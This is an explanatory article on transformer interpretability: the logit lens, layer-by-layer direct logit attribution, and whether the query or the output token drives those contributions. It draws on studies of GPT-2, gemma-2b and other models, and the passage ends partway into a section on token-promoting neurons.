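# The Logit Lens and Layer-by-Layer Logit Contributions: Does the Query or the Output Token Drive What a Transformer Says?

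## How a transformer's layers add up to a score for each token

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, continues a text one token, or piece of text, at a time. At each step, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and these scores determine how probable each token is. The transformer's layers each add something to a running total, from which the network computes the final scores. The logit lens is a method for calculating scores from the total at an earlier layer, before the network has finished.

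If "Paris" gets a high score after "The capital city of France is", the same arithmetic lets us ask which layers supplied that score, and whether they did so because of the text or because of something about the word "Paris". Both play a part, because each layer's addition to a token's score combines a vector the layer computes from the text with a fixed vector that belongs to the token. How much each vector contributes matters to anyone who wants to edit what a model says or stop it from producing a specific word.

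### From text to probabilities

A model's query, also called the prompt or input context, is the text the model is continuing. It is different from the "query vectors" used in attention, which is described below. The model first splits the query into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The model then looks up the vector for each token in the query.

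From then on, each position in the query has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream and adds a result to it. Because layers only add, a later layer can remove an earlier result only by adding its negative.

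A layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and only this block can bring information about "France" into the vector above "is". It has several heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and adds up information from them in proportion to those weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers, or neurons, through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention as routing information and MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts.

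After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. That number is the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

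Three tokens with logits of 5, 3 and 0 get probabilities of 87.6, 11.8 and 0.6 percent. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is always about 7.4 times as probable. A layer that raises the logits of "Paris" and "London" by the same amount therefore doesn't change how probable one is relative to the other.

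"Token" can refer to an input or an output. In the example, "is" and "France" are input tokens, which are part of the query. The residual stream at the final position starts as the embedding of "is". "Paris" is the output token, whose score is under study. The same vocabulary item can be both, as when a text repeats a word, so the claim that a score "depends on the token" is ambiguous unless we know which one is meant.

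### The logit as a sum

Write $x_0$ for the embedding at the final position, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the vectors that the attention and MLP blocks of layer $\ell$ add there. After $L$ layers the residual stream is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Leave normalization aside for a moment. The logit of token $t$ is the dot product of $x_L$ with the token's unembedding vector $u_t$, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use this to split the logit into separate amounts:

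$$z_t = u_t \cdot x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u_t \cdot a_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u_t \cdot m_\ell$$

Each vocabulary token's score has one term for the embedding and one for each block, so a model with 18 layers of two blocks each has 37 terms per token. Any term can be negative. The vector $u_t$ is the same for every query, while $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ can draw on the whole query. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so Ferrando and colleagues mostly track the gap between two candidates, such as "has" and "have", and ask which words of the query widened it.

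The embedding term can reflect only the last input token (and, in some models, its position). Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers would have only this term, and could at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a full model, the term still helps predict such pairs. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) treats the embeddings' share as a floor and sets it aside before comparing the other components.

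Each term measures only a block's direct effect on the score. If a block in layer 3 writes something that layer 15 reads and uses to raise the score for "Paris", the whole increase is counted under layer 15. A block with a small term may therefore still be important.

### The scale that every term shares

Real transformers normalize the residual stream before the unembedding. In the version called RMSNorm, the model divides the vector by its root mean square, a single number $s$ that measures its size, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. GPT-2 uses an older version, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry and adds a learned bias. Most of this is harmless. As Elhage and colleagues explain, the gains and the subtraction are fixed linear operations, so an analyst can fold them into the unembedding vector, and the bias only adds a constant to each token's logit, the same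 for every query. The division is what remains. With $\tilde{u}_t$ for the unembedding vector after folding, and the bias left out, the formula that Nguyễn (2024), in *Logit Prisms*, works with becomes

$$z_t = \frac{1}{s}\left(\tilde{u}_t \cdot x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \tilde{u}_t \cdot a_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \tilde{u}_t \cdot m_\ell\right)$$

The scale $s$ is computed from $x_L$, so it changes with the query. Within one query, contributions can be compared directly because every block and every token share the same $s$. If a block adds twice as much to the score for "Paris" as to the score for "London", that ratio is the same for any $s$. Comparisons between queries are less reliable, because a block could write the same vector for two queries and still show different contributions if the rest of the residual stream was larger in one of them.

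With the true $s$, the sum is exact. However, a term doesn't show what the logit would have been without that block, because removing the block changes $x_L$, which changes $s$ and therefore every other term. Analysts usually hold $s$ at its value from the original run anyway, so that the terms remain fixed amounts that add up to the logit. This has some empirical support. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) cites earlier observations that the scale varies little from one run to the next, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens.

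Holding the scale fixed can cause large errors in the terms for individual heads. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared two numbers for each attention head in GPT-2 Small, over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The first was the head's term for the correct next token with the scale held fixed. The second was the head's true effect, measured as the change in that token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and normalized again. On average, the two differed by 49 percent of the size of the true effect. Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to run with a constant in place of the division. Predictions became slightly worse, but the error fell to zero, so the fixed scale accounts for the whole discrepancy. GPT-2 Small is a very old and very small model, and the 49 percent figure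 may not carry over to others, but it is a good reason not to rely on small differences between heads.

Some components affect the logits largely by changing the scale $s$. The last MLP block of GPT-2 Medium contains "confidence neurons", which have large weights and push all logits by nearly the same amount, so their terms in the sum barely raise any token above the others. But by changing $s$, they can make the distribution sharper or flatter. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of each of three such neurons with its average, the ordinary model's predictions got worse, while those of the model without the division did not change.

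### Reading the sum before it is complete

The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. Barez and colleagues credit it to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who introduced it in 2020. A layer's contribution is the amount its output adds directly to a token's logit, which is the sum of that layer's attention and MLP terms. Measuring this contribution is called direct logit attribution. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the two methods as a pair, in which the lens gives the aggregate view and direct attribution isolates a single layer or head.

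Without normalization, the logit lens would show the running total of a token's score, and each layer's contribution would be the difference between consecutive readings. This doesn't hold with normalization, as the formulas set side by side in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) show. The model normalizes the full sum, while the lens normalizes only the sum so far, so each reading has its own scale.

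Made-up numbers show how much the lens reading and the running total can differ. Suppose that after layer 10 the dot product for "Paris" is 40, the scale of the residual stream is 5, and the scale at the end of the model will be 20. The lens reading is 40/5 = 8, while the running total, in units of the final logit, is 40/20 = 2. Layer 11 then adds 20 to the dot product, and the scale rises to 10. The lens reading falls by 2, to 60/10 = 6, although the layer contributed 20/20 = +1. All tokens in one reading are divided by the same scale, so their order doesn't change, apart from any effect of the bias. The lens is therefore safe for finding which tokens lead at a given layer, but direct attribution with the final scale is better for measuring how much a layer added.

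Some methods unembed the output of a single block without measuring its contribution in this sense. *TriLens* (2026), a system for detecting hallucinations, applies the lens separately to the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, each time with the final normalization. This normalization discards the size of a block's output, so the result shows which tokens the block promotes but not by how much.

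*PatchLens* (2026), a guide to the lens for people outside the field, also warns that later layers may displace a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information those layers use may never appear as a top-ranked token. Intermediate vectors may also be in a format that the unembedding cannot decode well, a problem that later versions of the lens are designed to correct.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

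In the original 2020 experiments, nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The lens's predictions converged gradually on the model's final prediction and often came close to it well before the last layer. In the middle layers, the token that ended up ranked first was usually already near the top, even when it was not yet first.

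The early guesses were mostly wrong, but many were sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the guesses at intermediate layers included "enormous" and "massive". After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one guess would have completed the word as "autoreceptor", before the model reached the correct "autoregressive". Some of the earliest layers produced nonsense. nostalgebraist described a rough progression from nonsense to shallow guesses that had the right part of speech or register, and then to better guesses, though some of these phases were sometimes missing.

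A transformer's design doesn't guarantee that its intermediate layers are readable. Each layer could in principle rotate the vector into a new coordinate system, and the unembedding would then produce gibberish until the last layer. In nostalgebraist's explanation, the intermediate layers are readable because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and because training penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones.

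After the first layer, however, the reading already resembled the final output more than the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual shift from input to output across the layers. A follow-up measurement softened the result somewhat, because the input token dropped sharply in the ranking but often only to somewhere in the hundreds or thousands, out of some 50,000. The information was not lost, either. Given a passage that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it, GPT-2 correctly produced the second "plasma", even though the word rose to the top of the readings only in the last few layers.

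### How "Paris" wins in gemma-2b

Nguyễn's study examines the individual terms of the sum in gemma-2b, a small 18-layer Google model, as it completes "The capital city of France is". The charts cover nine capitals, including "Paris". The embedding term is large and positive, and the first attention block's term is negative and about the same size.

Nguyễn's tentative explanation is that gemma-2b uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. A vector has a large dot product with itself, so the residual stream initially favors repeating the input token strongly, and the model has to cancel this before it can predict anything else. GPT-2 also shares its vectors, which would help to explain why the input token vanished so abruptly from nostalgebraist's readings. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints of heads that attend mainly to the current token and delete what is there. But the last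 input token is "is", while the charts show capital cities. Shared vectors explain a high score for "is", but they can raise the cities' scores only if the cities' vectors have something in common with that of "is". Whatever the cause, any part of these two early terms that is equal for all nine cities doesn't help distinguish "Paris" from the others.

The choice shows up much later, in the attention block of layer 15, which gives "Paris" a clearly larger amount than the other eight cities. Nguyễn broke this contribution down by head and by position, and found that most of the advantage came through head 6, reading from the position of "France". The largest part of what head 6 passed on came from the embedding of "France" itself, rather than from what earlier layers had added at that position. Head 6 in effect applies a matrix that turns a country's vector into a higher score for its capital.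 When applied to the embeddings of eight other countries, the same matrix favored the right capital for all eight, including Moscow for Russia and Hanoi for Vietnam.

The result is neat, but the evidence is narrow. The decomposition uses one prompt and fixes the attention weights and scales at their values for that prompt. The test on other countries used only the matrix, without running the model on eight new queries. Nguyễn also did not remove head 6 to see whether "Paris" would still get the highest score.

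An MLP block can also determine the answer. For the query "7+2=", the term that set "9" apart from the other digits came from the MLP block of layer 16. Most of that block's 16,384 neurons were inactive, and no single active neuron strongly favored "9". One separated odd digits from even ones, another favored "7", and a third worked against "7". The sum of the neurons' contributions was highest for "9".

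## How to separate the token's share from the query's share

When gemma-2b completed "The capital city of France is", the attention block of layer 15 added more to the score of "Paris" than to the scores of eight other capitals. A single query can't show whether the block does this after any text or only after texts about France. To find out, we need its contributions to several tokens on several queries, and a rule for separating the token's share from the query's.

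### Four parts of one contribution

Let $c(\ell,q,t)$ be the amount that layer $\ell$ adds to the logit of token $t$ on query $q$. For one layer, these amounts fill a table with a row for each query and a column for each token. Two-way analysis of variance, a standard method in statistics, splits every entry of such a table into four parts:

$$c(\ell,q,t) = m(\ell) + a(\ell,q) + b(\ell,t) + g(\ell,q,t)$$

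Here $m(\ell)$ is the average of the whole table. The average of the row for query $q$ differs from it by $a(\ell,q)$, and the average of the column for token $t$ differs from it by $b(\ell,t)$. Whatever remains is $g(\ell,q,t)$. (These letters stand for single numbers, not for the block outputs $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ in the earlier formulas.)

The term $b$ comes from a column average over all the queries, so it is the token share, the part that a token receives whatever the query. The remainder $g$ is the query-specific share. The term $a$ is the amount added equally to all tokens on one query. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) splits residual stream vectors with an equation of the same form, but it separates the effects of text and position in the text rather than query and output token.

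Because each contribution is a dot product, the two shares can also be written in terms of vectors. Let $w_\ell(q)$ be the layer's output on query $q$ divided by the final scale $s$, and let $\bar{w}_\ell$ be its average over the queries. Let $\bar{u}$ be the average of the unembedding vectors $\tilde{u}_t$. Then

$$b(\ell,t) = (\tilde{u}_t - \bar{u}) \cdot \bar{w}_\ell \qquad g(\ell,q,t) = (\tilde{u}_t - \bar{u}) \cdot (w_\ell(q) - \bar{w}_\ell)$$

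The token share is therefore what a layer would add to a token's logit, relative to other tokens' logits, if it wrote its average output regardless of the text. It depends on that average as well as on the token's vector, so a layer whose outputs average to zero has no token share for any token.

### What softmax ignores

Adding up each part over all the layers, with the embedding counted as one more layer, gives totals $M$, $A(q)$, $B(t)$ and $G(q,t)$. In the softmax formula, the factor $e^{M+A(q)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

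$$p(t \mid q) = \frac{e^{B(t)+G(q,t)}}{\sum_v e^{B(v)+G(q,v)}}$$

Only the token share and the query-specific share can change the output, because adding the same amount to all of a query's logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that two tables of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by a constant in each query's row. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues observed this cancellation in Olmo 7B Instruct, where layer 31 raised the logits of all tokens without affecting their probabilities.

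If $G$ were zero everywhere, the right-hand side would not contain $q$ at all. The model would give the same probabilities after every query, and its top token after a question about France would also be its top token after a line of code. Models do answer different queries differently, so some layer must have a query-specific share. This settles less than it might seem to, because it leaves open how large that share is and which layers supply it. Token $t$ beats token $v$ when

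$$G(q,t) - G(q,v) > B(v) - B(t)$$

so the token share works like a handicap in a race. It is the same on every query, but it can still decide a close one.

The cancellation also makes it risky to interpret a single token's raw profile, meaning its layer contributions listed from first layer to last. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) proves that adding one vector to every unembedding vector changes no probability. If the added vector is the negative of the unembedding vector for "Paris", the model gives the same probabilities as before, but every layer now contributes zero to "Paris" on every query. This changes $m$ and $a$ but not $b$ or $g$.

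Subtracting the average unembedding vector first, a step called centering, removes this ambiguity. The average is not negligible. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, trace a common training failure, in which logits grow without limit, to a shift that all the unembedding vectors share. Centering the vectors after every training step prevented this failure in models of up to 221 million parameters and barely changed the best achievable loss.

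You still need the queries after centering, because the similarity between two token vectors doesn't determine whether the tokens can tie for first place. Nielsen constructs a model with five centered label vectors in two dimensions. No input can make one pair of labels tie for first place, although their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). Another pair can tie with a similarity of about −0.6.

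### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model with two layers and a three-token vocabulary answers one query about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy.

| | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer, France query | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Early layer, Italy query | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Late layer, France query | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Late layer, Italy query | 2 | 6 | 1 |
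| Final logits, France query | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Final logits, Italy query | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The early layer adds 1 on average and adds the same amounts for both queries, so $a$ and $g$ are zero. Its token share is (−1, −1, 2). The late layer adds 3 on average for each query, so $a$ is zero again. Its columns average 4, 4 and 1, so its token share is (1, 1, −2). Subtracting the overall average and the token share leaves a query-specific share of (2, −2, 0) for France and (−2, 2, 0) for Italy.

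The usual way to compare the sizes of the parts is to sum their squares. The squared deviations of the entries from their layer's mean add up to 40, with 12 in the early layer and 28 in the late one. The token share accounts for 12 in each layer, or 24 of the 40. By this measure, the output token accounts for 60 percent of the variation, and the combination of query and token accounts for the other 40 percent.

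But the token shares of the two layers are exact opposites, so they sum to zero for every token. The final logits are a constant 4 plus $g$, and $g$ decides both answers because all three tokens would tie without it. Contributions with opposite signs cancel when the model adds them, but their squares do not.

The conclusion reverses if the late layer adds 4 to "the" instead of 1. The query-specific share stays the same, but the final logits become (6, 2, 7) and (2, 6, 7), so "the" has the highest logit for both queries. The token share now determines both answers, even though its part of the squared variation has fallen from 60 to 43 percent.

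### Looking only at the queries a token wins

We can add a third query to the original example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", with the same numbers as the first query, about France. The profile of the token "Paris" is then (0, 6) on both of these queries and (0, 2) on the Italy query. Anyone who collects only queries answered "Paris" will leave out the Italy query and find (0, 6) every time, so the profile will look like a fixed property of the word.

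This is a selection error. "Paris" wins on exactly those queries where the query-specific share favors it, so averaging over only its wins puts part of $g$ into the column average. In the original two-query table, the late layer's average for "Paris" is 4 over both queries but 6 over the wins, and the extra 2 is miscounted as token share. A sample with only France queries leaves no query-specific share.

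Selecting by outcome can also create false relations between layers. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) discusses the general problem in epidemiology. If two variables independently influence a third, choosing a sample by the third can make the two look related. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each of two layers adds either 0 or 4 to "Paris", independently of the other, and that "Paris" wins whenever the total is at least 4. Among the wins, a 0 from one layer always goes with a 4 from the other. This happens only because the sample excludes the cases where both layers added 0, but it could easily be mistaken for one layer compensating for the other.

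A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. Well-known studies of factual recall used 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and assumed that the model was remembering the facts. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues judged that 510 of these completions probably relied on shortcuts, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorized.

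They then built separate datasets for recall, shortcuts and guesswork in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. The evidence pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers for exact recall, and to late MLP blocks at the last position for shortcuts and guesses. Averaging over correct answers mixes these patterns, so the resulting profile may not match any of them.

Researchers still select or group their data by outcome. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) pools scores only over trials that pass a correctness filter, and *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) groups answer options by their final rank before averaging. This is reasonable for finding heads that retrieve an answer, or the layer where a ranking settles, but it can't show what a given token receives regardless of the query.

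### Comparisons that separate the shares

Three comparisons together avoid the selection error:

1. *The same answer from different queries.* "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" should both produce "Paris". If the centered profiles differ, the query matters. If they match, the result is ambiguous, because the query-specific share could be favoring "Paris" in the same way both times.
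2. *The same query with rival tokens.* Subtracting the contribution to "Rome" from the contribution to "Paris" removes $m$ and $a$ and leaves the differences in $b$ and $g$. Ferrando and colleagues used "has" and "have" in this way, and *For What Reason?* (2026) uses "able" and "unable". To pull $b$ and $g$ apart, the comparison needs a second query that the rival wins. In the late layer of the invented example, "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 on the France query and trails by 4 on the Italy query. The average lead, 0, is the difference in token share. The swing of 4 to either side is the difference in query-specific share.
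3. *The token scored where it is not the answer.* This means measuring what each layer adds to "Paris" on the Italy query, or in the middle of a recipe. A real token share has to appear there too.

A full table of queries and tokens contains all three comparisons, and filling it takes only one run of the model per query. Each run yields every layer's output, and the dot products of that output with the unembedding vectors give the layer's contribution to the logit of every token in the vocabulary.

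The queries should be chosen so that each answer is correct about equally often. They should also end in the same input token, since the embedding term depends on it. Differences in the scale $s$ between queries can also look like a query-specific share, which repeating the analysis with one common value of $s$ would reveal. None of these comparisons identifies which words of the query produced $g$. Input attribution methods, such as the one in *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), are designed for that.

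### Why a correlation, a variance share and a causal effect can disagree

The correlation between two profiles measures whether they rise and fall at the same layers, regardless of their height. The profiles of "Paris" in the invented example, (0, 6) and (0, 2), correlate perfectly, although "Paris" ranks first on one query and last on the other. That is trivial with only two layers, but fifty-layer profiles would also correlate perfectly if each layer added a third as much on the Italy query. A high correlation may also come from $m$. If the late layers add a lot to every token's logit, all raw profiles rise together at the end, but softmax discards this shared rise.

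A variance share measures how much of the spread in one particular sample is associated with the token. In a dispute over how far genes and environment determine human traits, the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to reading such shares as causes in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). He argued that if two men lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. A layer contribution is more like the second case, since neither the layer's output nor the token's vector adds anything without the other.

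Lewontin also pointed out that the shares depend on which cases are in the sample. With nine France queries for every Italy query, the token share in the invented example rises from 60 to 86 percent, although the model hasn't changed. Song and Zhong's measurements also vary with the text used. In Llama 2, the relative size of the part that depends only on position was 0.07 on Wikipedia text and 0.21 on code from GitHub.

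The choice of sample can also change which share a real effect belongs to. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that MLP blocks in Olmo raised the scores of all four answer letters on multiple-choice questions, whichever letter was right. That effect counts as token share in a sample of such questions, but it would be mostly query-specific in a sample dominated by novels and recipes, where the letter "C" is rarely a likely next token.

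Another problem is that the split assigns as much variation as possible to the averages and only the remainder to $g$, so a large token share is weak evidence about mechanism. In genetics, Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits*, showed that simulated traits produced entirely by interactions between genes often looked mostly additive under this kind of split. When they rewrote the equation to assign variation to interactions first, interactions accounted for most of it under most conditions, even in purely additive traits.

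A causal effect is the change in the output when someone changes part of the model. In the invented example, if the late layer doesn't read from the early one, deleting the early layer changes neither answer. Deleting the late layer makes the model answer "the" to both queries. In a real transformer, later layers do read what earlier ones wrote, so adding up contributions can't replace the experiment of changing a layer and measuring the output. When Wiegreffe and colleagues intervened on Olmo, for example, layer 24 determined the chosen letter, but layers 26 and 29 directly increased that letter's score the most.

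Different interventions test different shares. In activation patching, a researcher copies a component's output from a run on one query into a run on another. Both outputs contain the same average $\bar{w}_\ell$, so if we consider only direct effects, the swap changes $a$ and $g$ but not the token share. Patching between France and Italy queries can show that the query-specific share matters, but if patching a layer has no effect, its token share may still be important. Subtracting $\bar{w}_\ell$ from the layer's output on every query would test the token share directly.

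The direction of patching also matters. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying a component's activations from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The guide recommends measuring the result as a difference between logits, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares the two metrics in an experiment on the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL, using a ratio of how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of the subject. The ratio was 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with logit differences.

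## The case that the output token drives the layer contributions

The case for the output token is that much of what the layers add to a token's logit is about the same for every query. Activation patching misses these contributions. Each token's unembedding vector is fixed after training, and some parts of a network produce nearly the same output after any text. Some tokens' logits should therefore rise, and others fall, at the same layers whatever the input. On this view, the query still determines many answers, but it does so by adjusting scores that the network would have produced anyway.

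For example, GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds a learned bias, which contributes a fixed amount to each token's logit on every query. The LessWrong post *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, about a variant of the logit lens, reports a correlation of 0.656 between these amounts and the tokens' log frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. Common tokens therefore tend to have an advantage before any layer has run. Subtracting the bias changed the tracked token's rank in the first layer's logit lens reading from 43 to 910.

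This bias adds a token share to the logit that doesn't come from any layer. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models have no such bias, so a constant preference in them would have to come from the embedding or the layers.

### A fixed list of scores and a variable multiplier

An MLP neuron writes the same output vector $d$ every time, multiplied by its activation. The dot products of $d$ with the unembedding vectors form a fixed list of scores, one for each token, and the query controls only the multiplier. Let $h(q)$ be the neuron's activation on query $q$ divided by the final scale $s$. After centering, the neuron directly adds this amount to the logit of token $t$:

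$$h(q)\,(\tilde{u}_t - \bar{u}) \cdot d$$

Putting the average multiplier $\bar{h}$ in place of $h(q)$ gives the token share, and the deviation from that average gives the query-specific share. As a fraction of the summed squares, the token share is the square of the average multiplier divided by the average of its square:

$$\frac{\bar{h}^2}{\overline{h^2}}$$

A neuron with a constant multiplier scores 1, so everything it adds is token share. A neuron that has the same nonzero multiplier on one query in a hundred and is silent on the rest scores 0.01. A neuron whose multiplier is +1 on half of the queries and −1 on the other half scores 0. All three neurons have a fixed output vector, so finding such a vector in a model's weights doesn't show that the neuron's contribution is fixed.

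### Outlier dimensions and the constant push towards "the"

The same formula applies to a single entry, or dimension, of the final vector that the model compares with the unembedding vectors. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for dimensions with a large multiplier on most inputs. They had eight models predict what came next in 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. A dimension counted as an outlier if its absolute value was among the largest 1 percent on at least half of the passages. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers, out of several thousand dimensions.

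A logit is a sum over dimensions, so it splits exactly into a part from the set $O$ of outliers and a part from the rest. With $y$ for the final normalized vector,

$$z_t = \sum_{i \in O} y_i\,u_{t,i} + \sum_{i \notin O} y_i\,u_{t,i}$$

Macocco and colleagues then set either the outliers or all the other dimensions to zero. The table gives the percentage of next tokens that each model predicted correctly.

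| Model | Outlier dimensions | All dimensions | Without outliers | Outliers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

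Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Without its outliers, Pythia predicted 11,116 distinct tokens over the 50,000 passages, up from 7,504. With only its outliers, it predicted 195 distinct tokens, including "the" 15,272 times and "a" 5,015 times. OLMo's outliers also favored "the" most, while Llama's favored "in" and the comma.

This could still be a response to the query if the outliers raised "the" only where "the" was a sensible continuation. Macocco and colleagues checked by measuring how much the outliers added to "the" when the model predicted a different token. The outliers added about 5 to the logit of "the" whether Pythia predicted "the" or "States", and they added only a little to "States". An advantage of 5 makes a token about 148 times as probable relative to one that gets nothing, but the other 5,084 dimensions favored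 "States" by even more. Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern with other words. This is about as close to a pure token share as one could expect in a working model.

The push does not appear in every model. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the logits sum to almost zero, and StableLM's outliers matter for accuracy but favor no particular token. Setting a dimension to zero removes its variation as well as its average, so the token share may not account for all of the lost accuracy. Even in the models with the push, the outliers alone predict at most 7.4 percent of tokens correctly.

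The split is also by dimension, not by layer, so it doesn't directly show which layers supply the push. There is some indirect evidence that the last layer does. In most of the models, many of these dimensions become outliers only near the end, and they overlap heavily with the directions in which the last MLP block can write most strongly. The final normalization's learned weights enlarge some of them further.

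Pythia favored common words before most of its outlier dimensions appeared. After 500 training steps, it had only one outlier dimension, but it predicted just 667 distinct tokens and overused "the", "that" and "and". By step 4,000 it had dozens of outlier dimensions, and removing them lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Removing the outliers from the finished model lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the preference became concentrated in a few dimensions during training, which freed the others to respond to context.

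### Frequent tokens lead in the early layers

If the last layer favors frequent tokens, the early layers might do so even more, since the model has done less processing of the query by then. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* on GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used the tuned lens, a logit lens with a correction trained for each layer to bring its predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. For queries, they used Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They grouped the vocabulary by frequency and recorded which group each layer's top-ranked token came from.

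In Pythia, the top-ranked token after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens on more than 75 percent of queries. By the last layer, this share had fallen to about 33 percent. These ten tokens make up roughly a quarter of the text. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent ranked first on about 10 percent of queries in the early layers and about four times as often at the end. Llama 3 showed a similar trend.

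Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". Without information about the text, a model does best by guessing a common word, and it replaces the guess as information arrives. In Pythia, when the first layer guessed one of the ten most common tokens, the model had replaced that guess by the last layer about 80 percent of the time. It almost always replaced guesses that were rare tokens.

These numbers support the token-driven reading much better for early guesses than for final answers, because a preference that the model overturns four times out of five can't explain most of its output. The numbers also measure a running total rather than layer contributions. The plain logit lens doesn't show the pattern, so it might come partly from the tuned lens, although Gupta and colleagues' checks suggest otherwise.

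Gupta and colleagues also grouped the model's final predictions by part of speech and recorded the earliest layer at which each prediction ranked first. In both Pythia and Llama 3, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top-ranked token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction if that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark.

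Selection may partly explain why each kind of word seems to have its own layer. The measurement covers only queries for which the word is the model's final output, so if "the" leads in the early layers by default, it will appear to settle early in those cases. Selection is not the whole explanation, because Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last layer at which the token moved into first place, and function words still came earlier.

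The other problem is that function words are easier to predict. English grammar often leaves little choice about where "of" goes, while many nouns could follow "the". Frequency and predictability are hard to separate without comparing the same token in easy and hard contexts. In the study's experiment on factual answers, when Pythia produced a correct answer three tokens long, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict, as "York" is after "New". The three positions contain different tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, but it suggests that the preceding text has a large effect on how early a token settles.

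### Neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens

The outlier dimensions favor a handful of very common tokens. To extend the case to words like "Paris" or "1970", there would have to be components that push on those tokens too. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found many neurons whose output vectors do this. They took the fixed list of scores for each neuron in five copies of GPT-2 Medium, trained from different random starting points, and described three patterns:

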